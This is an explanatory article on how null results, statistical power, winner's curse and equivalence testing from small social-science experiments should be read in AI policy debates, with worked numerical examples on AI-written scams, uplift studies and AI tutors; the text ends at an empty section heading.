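# How null findings in small social science experiments should inform AI policy decisions

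## What a null finding is and where it enters a policy argument

A null finding is an estimated effect that researchers cannot distinguish from zero at their chosen significance level. Researchers usually report this as "no significant effect", which many readers shorten to "no effect". Null findings are common in experiments on how AI affects people, such as tests of whether a chatbot helps an untrained person do laboratory work or whether programmers finish sooner with an AI assistant.

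Experimental findings reach policymakers, sometimes through advocates. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, report that uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system, increasingly inform decisions about the most capable models. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, describes "issue advocates", who support one policy and present evidence that narrows the options. A null finding is useful to them because it looks conclusive and can be stated in one sentence.

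### From an experiment to an interval

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether scam messages written by AI fool more people than scam messages written by hand. Researchers run a randomised experiment in which they assign 2,500 people by chance to read one kind or the other, 1,250 in each group. Apart from the messages they read, the groups should differ only by luck, so the researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the messages if it is larger than luck would plausibly produce. If 50% of the people who read the hand-written messages take them for genuine, and 53% of those who read the AI-written ones do, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points.

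A different 2,500 people would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For two groups of *n* people each, and an outcome that occurs in about half of them, it is roughly √(0.5/*n*), which comes to 2 percentage points here. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

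The American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually includes the null hypothesis, which is that the true effect is zero. An estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 2 gives p = 0.13. So if AI-written messages fooled people exactly as often as hand-written ones, about 13 in 100 experiments of this size would still show a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is not significant. A p-value of 0.13 does not mean that the effect has a 13% chance of being zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts that reading first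 in its list of 25 mistakes. The calculation assumes that the effect is zero, so it cannot also give the probability that it is.

A 95% confidence interval is more useful to a regulator. It runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.9 to +6.9 points, and contains every effect size that the same kind of test would fail to reject, including 0, 3 and 6 points. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, 95% of them would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions held (a sound random draw, and analyses chosen before seeing the results). The 95% describes the method, because any single interval either contains the true effect or misses it.

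Greenland and colleagues use these same figures to show how little the word "significant" conveys. If researchers repeated the scam experiment with 5,000 people in each group and again found a gap of 3 points, the standard error would be 1 point and p would be 0.003. The estimated effect is the same in both experiments, yet a headline writer would call the second a discovery and the first a failure to find anything.

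### Three nulls with different meanings

Suppose the regulator decides, before seeing any data, that a rise of 3 points or more would justify a rule. Three points is then the smallest effect size of interest. The results of all the invented experiments below are "not significant".

| Experiment | People per group | Estimated rise in people fooled (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
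| Small | 100 | 2 | −12 to +16 | 0.78 |
| Very large | 4,800 | 0.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | 0.62 |
| Mid-sized | 1,250 | 3 | −0.9 to +6.9 | 0.13 |

The small experiment is inconclusive. AI-written messages might fool 16 more people in every hundred, or 12 fewer, and the regulator knows about as much as before. The very large experiment is a real answer: its whole interval lies below 3 points, so the data rule out a rise big enough to justify the rule. That makes it an informative null. (Statisticians have a formal version of this comparison, the equivalence test.)

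Most of the mid-sized experiment's interval lies on the harmful side of zero, and its best single estimate equals the regulator's threshold. Unless there was a strong prior reason to expect no difference, AI-written messages probably do fool more people, and the experiment was too small to establish it. A regulator who treats this result as evidence of no effect is very likely overlooking a real effect.

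Whether an interval includes zero is also a poor guide to how precise it is. Greenland and colleagues compare an interval from 5 to 40 with one from −5 to 10. Only the first is statistically significant, but it is more than twice as wide as the second.

*Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026) draws the same distinction in finance research, between "bounded" nulls, which rule out effects large enough to matter, and "vacuous" nulls, which do not. Tan adds that anyone who reads a non-significant result as "no effect" has implicitly set the threshold for what matters wherever the edge of the interval happened to fall. For the small scam experiment, that means treating 16 extra victims per hundred as negligible.

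Tan also shows that data can support only half of a "no effect" claim. In one worked example, the interval runs from −0.018 to +0.034, and the smallest change that matters is 0.02 in either direction. The data exclude a harm that matters but leave open a benefit that matters. Which end of the interval to check therefore depends on the claim, and someone who asserts "no harm" has to show that the harmful end is too small to matter. Readers can check this by rebuilding the interval from the published estimate and standard error.

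### Absence of evidence

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note in the *BMJ*, gave medicine a name for the mistake of treating an inconclusive study as proof of no effect. Altman and Bland objected to doctors calling non-significant trials "negative". One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it was real. The researchers concluded that the treatments worked equally well, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

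The other example did more harm. Researchers ran 24 randomised trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks, and only five reached significance. The pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the individually non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the drug's value. Counting null findings therefore does not help, and may make matters worse. Greenland and colleagues show that, in a simple case, five studies with p = 0.10 each, none of them significant, combine to p = 0.01.

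Despite thirty years of warnings, researchers still often present non-significant findings as evidence of no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examines the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. It estimates that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding presented it as no effect, while 4% to 8% said explicitly that the study might have missed a real effect. The coding was strict and counted phrases such as "the groups were similar" as errors, but 54% to 62% explicitly claimed that there was no effect in the wider population. The problem appears somewhat less common in economics. Tan cites an audit by Fitzgerald of 135 papers with null claims in leading journals, of which roughly one to two thirds could not rule out economically significant effects.

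Null findings still have value. The research network EGAP says in its guide for policymakers, *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, that a precise null is evidence and that researchers should publish it. But a large p-value alone does not show that a null is precise. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

### No harm, no remedy, no benefit

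In AI policy, people put null findings to three different uses, and the uses differ in who has to come up with evidence.

Opponents of a rule point to a study that found no harm. In an experiment by Mouton and colleagues, for example, 15 teams planned biological attacks using the web, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot made no significant difference (p = 0.64), according to the survey of past trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Arguing from that result to "no safeguard needed" puts the burden of proof on whoever fears the harm, usually a regulator acting for the public. Altman and Bland doubted that this is the right default in public health, questioning whether missing evidence can justify inaction. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high an evidentiary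 standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that the first AI rules aim at producing evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that weak studies can also trigger needlessly burdensome obligations.

A company that wants a requirement dropped needs a different null, one about the remedy. Suppose an experiment finds that readers who see an "AI-generated" label on a political message are persuaded about as much as readers who see none. The harm is no longer in dispute here, and the legislators or agency staff who defend the label must show that it works. EGAP's guide warns that a null rarely means "the intervention didn't work", and illustrates this with a programme that offers pupils counselling by text message to raise school attendance.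 The programme might fail because the pupils in most need never met a counsellor, or because it added little to the counselling that schools already gave. A label could likewise fail because few readers noticed it, and the result would then be little evidence about the effect of a label they could not miss.

Critics of AI also like to quote null findings that a tool brought no benefit. Paskov and colleagues cite a trial of software developers' productivity, by Becker and colleagues, as one that did not find that AI access improved performance. A school board or hospital that declines to buy a system because of such a finding puts the burden of proof on the vendor. Altman and Bland thought this usually reasonable for new treatments, since doctors should not accept one without positive evidence in its favour. An imprecise null is therefore a fair reason to wait, but it does not justify announcing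 that the tool is useless, because a worthwhile gain may lie well inside the confidence interval.

The same wide interval can therefore help an AI developer in an argument about safety and hurt that developer in an argument about sales. A simple check of good faith is whether someone who dismisses a 15-team study that finds no harm also declines to rely on an equally small one that finds no benefit. A party that wins the argument whenever the result is null also has little reason to pay for a study with more participants.

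### Why the experiments are small

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. If a study split 110 people into two equal groups and measured a yes-or-no outcome that about half of them showed, the confidence interval would extend about 19 percentage points either side of the estimate. The biological trials often have fewer than 110 participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants, and the largest earlier biological trial in its comparison had 153.

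Part of the reason is that the right people are scarce or out of reach. Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. One interviewee wanted practising lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time costs too much. A rigorous study of a long task can also take months or years, and by then developers may have replaced the model under test. Researchers can easily rerun an automated test on the newer model, but rerunning an experiment requires new participants. A team that needs an answer before a release date will tend to take the participants it can get.

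Some researchers keep their studies small on principle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how people work with the AI system. Part of its argument is that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. This approach is defensible for learning how novices use a chatbot in the lab. The problem arises when someone cites the lack of a significant difference in such a study as though the study had been designed as a hypothesis test.

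*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers state what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show, especially when limited resources led to a small sample. If a developer leaves this out, readers have to work out the interval themselves, and Paskov and colleagues found that published results often omit key details of method.

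## Statistical power: what a small experiment can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant estimate if an effect of a given size exists. A study with 35% power to detect an effect will miss it about two times in three, and every miss gets reported as a null finding. Researchers can calculate power before they recruit anyone, and readers can do so afterwards from the sample size.

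### The minimum detectable effect

In an experiment that compares two groups of *n* people on an outcome such as a test score, the standard deviation σ measures how widely people's scores spread. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is σ√(2/*n*), and the difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter evenly around the truth, so half of them fall short of the line and power is 50%. For 80% power the truth has to lie further out, so that only a fifth of estimates fall short. On a bell curve, a fifth of the values lie more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability,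 usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule, rearranged to find the sample size. Each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people to detect an effect of size δ. The table applies the formula to three sample sizes.

| People per group | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent for a yes-or-no outcome near 50% (points) | Power if the true effect is 0.2 | Power if the true effect is 0.5 |
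|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 40 | 11% | 42% |
| 55 | 0.53 | 27 | 18% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 6 | 99% | over 99% |

By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium, but small effects can be worth having. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a school district that would pay for a reading app if it raised scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The district would need about 400 pupils per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and a trial with 25 per group would miss it nine times in ten. Changes to websites usually have much smaller effects. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have run large programmes of online experiments, count a rise in sales conversion from 5% to 5.25% as a large win, an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations.

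Calling a study "underpowered" is an incomplete criticism unless it specifies the effect size. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* explains that a test has a different level of power for each effect size of interest. A trial with 55 people per group is a reasonable way to detect a large improvement in novices' performance from using a chatbot, but a poor way to detect a small one.

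### What lowers power further

These figures assume that the outcome is common or continuous, that researchers randomize each person individually, and that the question is about all participants rather than a subgroup. Experiments on AI often violate all three assumptions.

Rare outcomes are the most serious problem for research on harm. With 55 people per group, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 25% to 50%. If the doubling is from 1% to 2%, a study of that size would produce only one or two cases in total on average, and detecting the change with the same probability takes about 2,300 people per group. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of a website where 7.19% of visitors clicked a button. Detecting a 2% relative improvement in that rate takes more than 516,000 users per group. Severe misuse of AI is far rarer than a click, which is one reason researchers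 measure how well people do a task and infer the risk of harm from that.

Assigning whole groups instead of individuals also reduces power. Schools usually give an AI tutor to whole classes, and companies give an assistant to whole offices. People in the same group share a teacher or manager, so their outcomes tend to be similar. Suppose researchers assign 40 classes of 25 pupils, and a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 172 pupils assigned one by one. The minimum detectable effect rises from 0.18 to 0.43 standard deviations. To lower it substantially, the researchers need more classes, because even unlimited pupils per class would only reduce it to 0.40.

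Questions about subgroups require the largest samples. Policymakers often want to know whether AI helps novices more than experts, or persuades older voters more than younger ones. If each subgroup is half the sample, the standard error of the effect within each half is √2 times that of the overall effect, and the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the overall effect. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample. The difference is also usually smaller than the main effect. If it is half the size, detecting it takes another factor of four, or 16 times the original sample. A study just large enough to detect an overall effect is therefore far too small to show that novices and experts benefit equally.

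Researchers can recover some power by testing participants beforehand. If the earlier score accounts for half the variation in the later one, the minimum detectable effect with 55 people per group falls from 0.53 to 0.38. This may be the cheapest improvement for a team that cannot recruit more biologists or lawyers.

### How much power studies have in practice

Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected 16,649 hypothesis tests from 351 meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same question. They treated each pooled average as the true effect and calculated each test's power to detect it. Median power was about 10%. One test in ten reached 80% power, whereas the 131 methodologists they surveyed had guessed, on average, that 43% would. Power is similarly low in economics. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017)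 used 64,076 estimates and found median power of 18% or less, and an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024) gives a median of 7% for 31 leading journals.

*The Power of Science* (Wang, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) raises a good objection to these figures, which is that a pooled average can be a bad guide to the effect a single study was designed to detect. If positive and negative true effects in a literature average out near zero, for example, every study seems severely underpowered. Wang and colleagues instead assessed the power of about 748,000 estimates against fixed benchmark effect sizes. Median power for medium effects exceeded 80% in psychology, economics and political science but was well below that in medicine and environmental science. For small effects, research in all five fields was substantially underpowered.

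The 10% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic about political science, although Arel-Bundock and colleagues found that a third of tests would have less than 50% power even if every true effect were five times larger than the pooled estimate. The two approaches lead to the same conclusion about small effects. Small effects matter a great deal in AI policy because a slightly more persuasive chatbot can reach millions of people.

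Researchers tend not to notice when a study has low power. In a survey reported in *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, 89% of 214 respondents overestimated the power of designs with a small expected effect, and 95% underestimated the sample such an effect required. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) found power analyses in only 16% of experimental papers published between 2003 and 2023.

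The typical uplift study can establish a large benefit or danger but will usually miss a modest one. Paskov and colleagues reported a median of 110 participants, which in a simple two-group design means 55 people per group and a minimum detectable effect of 0.53. The three largest studies had minimum detectable effects of about 0.18 or less, and one of them had a minimum of about 0.08.

### What a null does to belief

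Suppose a regulator is weighing two possibilities: AI has no effect, or it has an effect of the size for which the study had power *P*. If there is no effect, the study returns a null 95% of the time. If the effect is real, it returns a null with probability 1 − *P*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. By Bayes' rule, the regulator should multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

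odds of "no effect" after a null = odds before × 0.95/(1 − *P*)

At 80% power the multiplier is 4.75, so a regulator who thought an effect and no effect equally likely should be 83% confident that there is no effect after a null result. At 35% power the multiplier is 1.46, and the same regulator should be only 59% confident. At 10% power it is 1.06, so a null result provides almost no evidence. Prior beliefs also matter. A regulator who was 80% sure of a harm should still be 73% sure after a null result at 35% power, and 46% sure after one at 80% power.

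Failed replications in real research produce similarly small shifts in belief. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how a replication with the same number of people should change belief in an experimental economics finding with p = 0.05. A successful replication lowers the probability that the true effect is near zero from 16% to 2%. A failed one raises it only to 21%, because such studies often fail to reach significance even when the effect is real.

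The formula is a simplification. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, criticise sorting effects into "none" and "real", because effects are rarely exactly zero and no finite study can distinguish zero from a tiny effect. They add that researchers do not know the true effect, so they cannot design a study to have a power of either 5% or 80% and nothing in between. A regulator can address both points by interpreting "no effect" as "an effect too small to matter" and calculating power for the smallest effect that would change the decision.

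A bigger weakness is that the formula uses only the label "not significant" and ignores the estimate. The next table returns to the invented scam-message experiments, where the regulator cared about a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of people fooled. It compares "no effect" with "a 3-point rise", first using only the label and then the full result. A multiplier below 1 counts against "no effect".

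| Experiment | Estimate (points) | Power to detect a 3-point rise | Multiplier from the label alone | Multiplier from the full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (100 per group) | 2 | 7% | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Mid-sized (1,250 per group) | 3 | 32% | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| Very large (4,800 per group) | 0.5 | 84% | 5.8 | 18 |

In the mid-sized experiment, the label "not significant" inclines the regulator towards "no effect", even though the data favour a 3-point rise by about three to one. In the very large experiment, the label understates how strongly the data count against a 3-point rise. The formula is best used only when a news report or a lobbyist's letter gives just the sample size and whether the result was significant.

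### When a null is the more informative result

*On Statistical Non-Significance* (Abadie, 2018) argues that null findings, which have so far looked like weak evidence, can be stronger evidence than significant ones. It considers how much readers should change their beliefs if they learn only whether a result was significant. An unexpected result changes beliefs more than an expected one. Most interventions have at least a slight effect, and a large enough study will detect almost any effect, so readers should expect a significant result from a very large study and be surprised by a null.

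In Abadie's worked example, a reader's prior belief about an effect follows a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. This prior gives a 24% chance that the effect lies within 0.5 of zero. A researcher takes ten measurements, each with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Before seeing the data, the reader should expect a significant result with 70% probability. A null result raises the 24% chance to 69%, and a significant result lowers it to 5%, so both outcomes are informative. With 1,000 measurements, the reader should expect significance with 97% probability. A significant result then lowers the chance that the effect is within 0.5 of zero only from 24% to 22%, while a null result raises it to nearly 100%.

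The argument depends on the sample being large enough that the reader expected a significant result, and on the reader having given little prior probability to an effect of exactly zero. Someone who strongly suspected that an intervention did nothing would learn a lot from a significant result. Abadie calculates that, in large samples, significance at the 5% level doubles the probability of a non-zero effect only if the reader had given at least a 53% probability to an effect of exactly zero. Abadie thinks such beliefs are seldom reasonable about, say, an anti-poverty programme.

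Most uplift studies fail the sample-size condition. With 55 people per group and a plausible effect of 0.2, a null result was expected, so it shouldn't change anyone's views much. Abadie's argument does apply to large pooled studies and to experiments that technology companies run on millions of users. A null result from one of those deserves at least as much attention as a significant finding.

### Power calculated after the fact

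When a study ends in a null, the researchers or their critics sometimes calculate "observed power" by treating the estimated effect as the true one. As Vu and Faridani note, this is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values correspond to lower observed power, so every null finding has low observed power, however good the study.

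The very large scam experiment had 84% power to detect the 3-point rise that the regulator cared about. Its observed power was only about 8%, because observed power is calculated from the estimate, which was half a point. A critic could be misled by that figure into calling the experiment hopelessly weak. The 84% figure is legitimate even after the results are in, because its effect size was chosen for the decision rather than taken from the estimate. The confidence interval is better still, since it also reflects what the study found.

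### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power distorts significant results too. With 25 people per group, an estimate has to exceed 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant estimate in the right direction must be more than 2.7 times the true effect, and significant estimates will average about 3.4 times the true effect. Researchers call this the winner's curse.

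A marketing article reported that rounding the corners of buttons on a website raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with more than 7 million users in total and found a pooled increase of 0.21% (p = 0.08). They calculate that even if the true effect had been 2%, the original experiment would have had 3% power, and a significant result in the right direction would have exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 28.

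Milder exaggeration is common. In political science, Arel-Bundock and colleagues found that significant estimates in the same direction as the pooled average were typically three times as large as that average, and 15% of significant estimates had the opposite sign. In economics, Ioannidis and colleagues judged nearly 80% of reported effects to be exaggerated, typically by a factor of two. Even so, van Zwet and colleagues concluded that significant results mostly have the right direction, though many would not reach significance if the study were repeated. Their analysis corrected for selective publication in 16 collections covering about 180,000 studies.

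Exaggerated estimates also lead to null findings, because researchers often plan a new study around an earlier estimate. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, examined 580 political science studies registered in 2024 that discussed their sample size. Of these, 84 took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study, and 246 did not explain where it came from. Liu and Yamamoto show that even an unbiased pilot estimate produces biased and very noisy estimates of power.

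Suppose a first study, with 25 people per group, reports that an AI tool raises some harmful behaviour by 0.69 standard deviations, when the true effect is 0.2. A second team plans for an effect of 0.69, concludes that 34 people per group will be enough, and ends up with 13% power. Its study has about a seven in eight chance of producing a null result, which opponents of regulation will cite as a failure to replicate, even though the tool had the same modest harmful effect in both experiments. Liu and Yamamoto advise researchers to base the sample size on an effect they have substantive reasons to want to detect. If a harm of 0.2 would matter, the second team needs about 400 people per group.

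## Equivalence testing: showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose the second team recruits 400 people per group and again finds no significant effect. It still has not shown that the harm is below 0.2 standard deviations, because an ordinary significance test only compares the estimate with zero. An equivalence test compares it with the smallest effect size of interest, also called the margin. The test starts by assuming that the effect is big enough to matter, and researchers may call the effect negligible only if the data contradict that assumption. Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* that this returns the burden of proof to whoever claims that there is no effect. Noisy data then make that claim harder to support, whereas under an ordinary test they help a researcher who is hoping for a null.

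### The two one-sided tests procedure

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI tutor changes pupils' test scores. Before seeing any data, they decide that a change of less than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction is too small to matter.

They then run two tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out an effect of +0.2 or more, and the other tests whether the data rule out an effect of −0.2 or less. To pass both, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each bound. Because the true effect cannot lie beyond both bounds at once, the risk of wrongly calling an important effect negligible stays at 5% even with two tests.

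A shortcut is to check the 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The study passes exactly when the whole interval lies between the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at its own end. The table shows the results for an estimated effect of 0.05 at three sample sizes.

| Pupils per group | 90% interval | p-value against zero | p-value against −0.2 | p-value against +0.2 | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
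|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.11 to 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 0.07 | No |
| 800 | −0.03 to 0.13 | 0.32 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 8,000 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | Yes |

Neither of the two smaller studies found a statistically significant effect. The one with 800 pupils per group supports the claim that the tutor's effect is too small to matter, but the one with 200 per group is inconclusive.

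The largest study's result is both statistically significant and equivalent to zero, because the tutor has a real effect that is too small to matter. Researchers often run an equivalence test only after an ordinary test is non-significant, so they would miss this result. Fitzgerald instead recommends "three-sided testing", which can show that an effect is larger than the margin, show that it is smaller, or leave the question undecided. An effect counts as important only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the margin.

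Equivalence tests need large samples. With fewer than 136 people per group, the 90% interval is too wide to fit between −0.2 and +0.2 even if the estimate is exactly zero. The typical uplift study has about 55 per group, so it cannot pass at this margin. Even if the true effect is zero, a study needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. The second team, with 400 per group, could rule out a harm of 0.2 only if its estimate was below about 0.08.

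The calculation itself is easy. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026), a guide in the journal *PNAS*, comes with a free online calculator that requires no coding.

### Non-inferiority tests and Bayes factors

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two bounds. A school that wants to replace human tutors with a cheaper AI tutor needs to know that pupils will not do much worse, but it does not need to rule out a gain. The study with 200 pupils per group passes this test because the lower end of its interval is −0.11, which excludes a loss of 0.2. It failed the equivalence test only because it could not exclude a gain of 0.2.

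Most "no harm" claims in AI policy are one-sided in this way. Researchers should name the direction in advance, because picking the more convenient end of the interval afterwards gives them two chances to pass the test.

A Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Usually one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero and the other that it comes from a specified range of non-zero values. Patra and Jha stress that evidence for an effect of exactly zero and evidence for a negligible effect support different claims. In the tutor studies, suppose the alternative hypothesis is that effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 pupils per group, the Bayes factor favours "exactly zero" by about 4.5 to 1, although the equivalence test could not exclude an effect of 0.2. With 8,000 per group, the Bayes factor favours "some effect"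 by nearly 5 to 1, although the equivalence test shows that the effect is negligible.

The Bayes factor also depends on the alternative hypothesis. It falls from 4.5:1 to 2:1 if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.5. A regulator seldom cares whether an effect is exactly zero, so the equivalence test usually answers the regulator's question better. Bayesian methods can also test whether an effect falls within a negligible range, and Fitzgerald cites simulations in which they led to much the same conclusions as the procedure above.

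### Setting the margin from the harm to a population

Suppose an AI-written message moves 0.5% of its readers from one candidate to another, which is a tiny effect in a survey experiment. If all 100 million voters in a country read the message and responded as the survey participants did, 500,000 votes would switch. The gap between the candidates would change by a million, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

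A regulator can run this calculation backwards, starting from the total harm that would justify action:

margin = smallest total harm that would justify action / number of people exposed

If the threshold is 500,000 votes and all 100 million voters are exposed, the margin is half a percentage point. If only 20 million are exposed, it is 2.5 points. The smaller margin makes the research much more expensive because it requires more participants. When the true effect is zero, researchers need about 5,000 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2.5-point shift, and about 124,000 per group for the same chance of ruling out a half-point shift.

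Conventional benchmarks can set the equivalence margin far too wide. For a choice that splits voters about evenly, the standard "small" effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points, so a researcher who used it as the margin would treat 10 million votes out of 100 million as negligible. Fitzgerald uses such benchmarks to assess a whole literature but warns that they are not generally valid for an individual research question.

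Costs can also determine the margin, as they did for the school district considering a reading app. A regulator could set the margin at the level of harm that would just justify the cost of a rule. The two bounds don't have to be the same distance from zero. Fitzgerald gives the example of a costly programme chosen over several alternatives, where even a small negative effect matters because the money could have gone elsewhere.

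### The objection that margins are arbitrary

The choice of margin can decide the result. The tutor study with 200 pupils per group fails the equivalence test at a margin of 0.20 and passes at 0.22, and few people could defend one of those numbers over the other. Anyone who wants to report "no effect" therefore has a reason to choose a wide margin. Fitzgerald sees strong evidence of this in medicine, citing a 2023 review of cardiovascular trials by Ofori and colleagues. The review found that the margins for deaths in non-inferiority trials were larger than the effects on deaths estimated in trials meant to show that a treatment was better.

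The standard reply is to fix the margin in advance, because choosing it after seeing the data can make the test meaningless. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) considers the extreme case of a researcher who looks at the data and then picks the smallest margin that passes. That researcher will claim equivalence every time. The error rate rises less if the data only partly influenced the choice.

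Even when researchers register the margin beforehand, they can choose one that is far too wide. Fitzgerald proposes that researchers ask independent experts or the people affected what the smallest meaningful effect would be, and use the median answer. This takes the choice away from the person with an interest in the result, though the margin will still depend on whom the researchers ask.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that a fixed margin can rarely be justified objectively, and that researchers should instead report the tightest bound their data support. For the tutor studies, they would report that the effect is below 0.21 with 200 pupils per group and below 0.13 with 800. The idea goes back to the statistician Westlake in 1976, but medical regulators adopted fixed margins, and the European Medicines Agency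 kept them in its 2025 draft rules.

Critics of Westlake's approach object that a study automatically passes an equivalence test at such a bound, because the bound is computed from the study's own data. One of them, Ng, calculated that an identical repeat of the study would pass at the same bound only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the result should be judged by how useful it is to someone making a decision. If harm grows with the size of the effect, a decision maker can convert the bound on the effect into a bound on the loss. Suppose a study puts the upper bound on a message's effect at 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence. A regulator who decides not to act then knows, with the same confidence, that at most 800,000 votes in 100 million are at stake. A yes-or-no answer at a fixed margin would be enough only if the loss depended solely on whether the effect exceeded that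 margin.

The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the confidence level in advance. Koobs and Koning also use e-values, a newer measure of evidence, to develop a version that lets researchers choose the level afterwards.

Reporting the bound seems the better default for published research, since agencies with different margins may use the same study. But the reader, rather than the researcher, can then choose a margin to suit the result. A lobbyist who sees a bound of 0.21 can claim that only effects above 0.25 ever mattered. An agency can prevent this by stating its own margin before the results come out.

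### How often published null claims pass

Fitzgerald's audit, which Tan cited, applied this kind of test to economists' null claims. Fitzgerald began with 279 null claims in the abstracts of 158 articles published between 2020 and 2023 in the five leading economics journals. More than 72% of the claims were made without reference to statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. Using public data, Fitzgerald reproduced 876 estimates behind 135 of the claims, from 81 articles, and converted them to common scales.

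Fitzgerald then tested each estimate against two lenient margins, 0.2 standard deviations and a partial correlation of 0.1. More than a quarter of published effects in economics are smaller than the second margin. For the average claim, about 36% of the supporting estimates failed the equivalence test at the first margin and over 60% failed at the second. Weighting the articles differently changed these rates by less than 2.5 percentage points.

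Researchers expected high failure rates. In a survey of 62 social scientists, the median respondent predicted rates of 35% to 38% but considered only 11% to 13% acceptable. Fitzgerald could have brought the actual rate at the second margin down to 13% only by treating a correlation of 0.32 as practically zero, and a correlation of 0.32 is larger than nearly three quarters of published effects.

The audit shows that a large share of the evidence behind prominent null claims was too weak to support them. Fitzgerald also concludes that many of these claims are probably false, but the failure rates alone do not establish that, because an imprecise study can fail an equivalence test even when the true effect is zero. With 200 people per group and no true effect, a study would fail a test with bounds of ±0.2 standard deviations about 72% of the time. Imprecision contributed more to the failures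 in the audit than large estimates did, even though the median estimate came from a sample of more than 3,500.

### Two AI experiments that tested for equivalence

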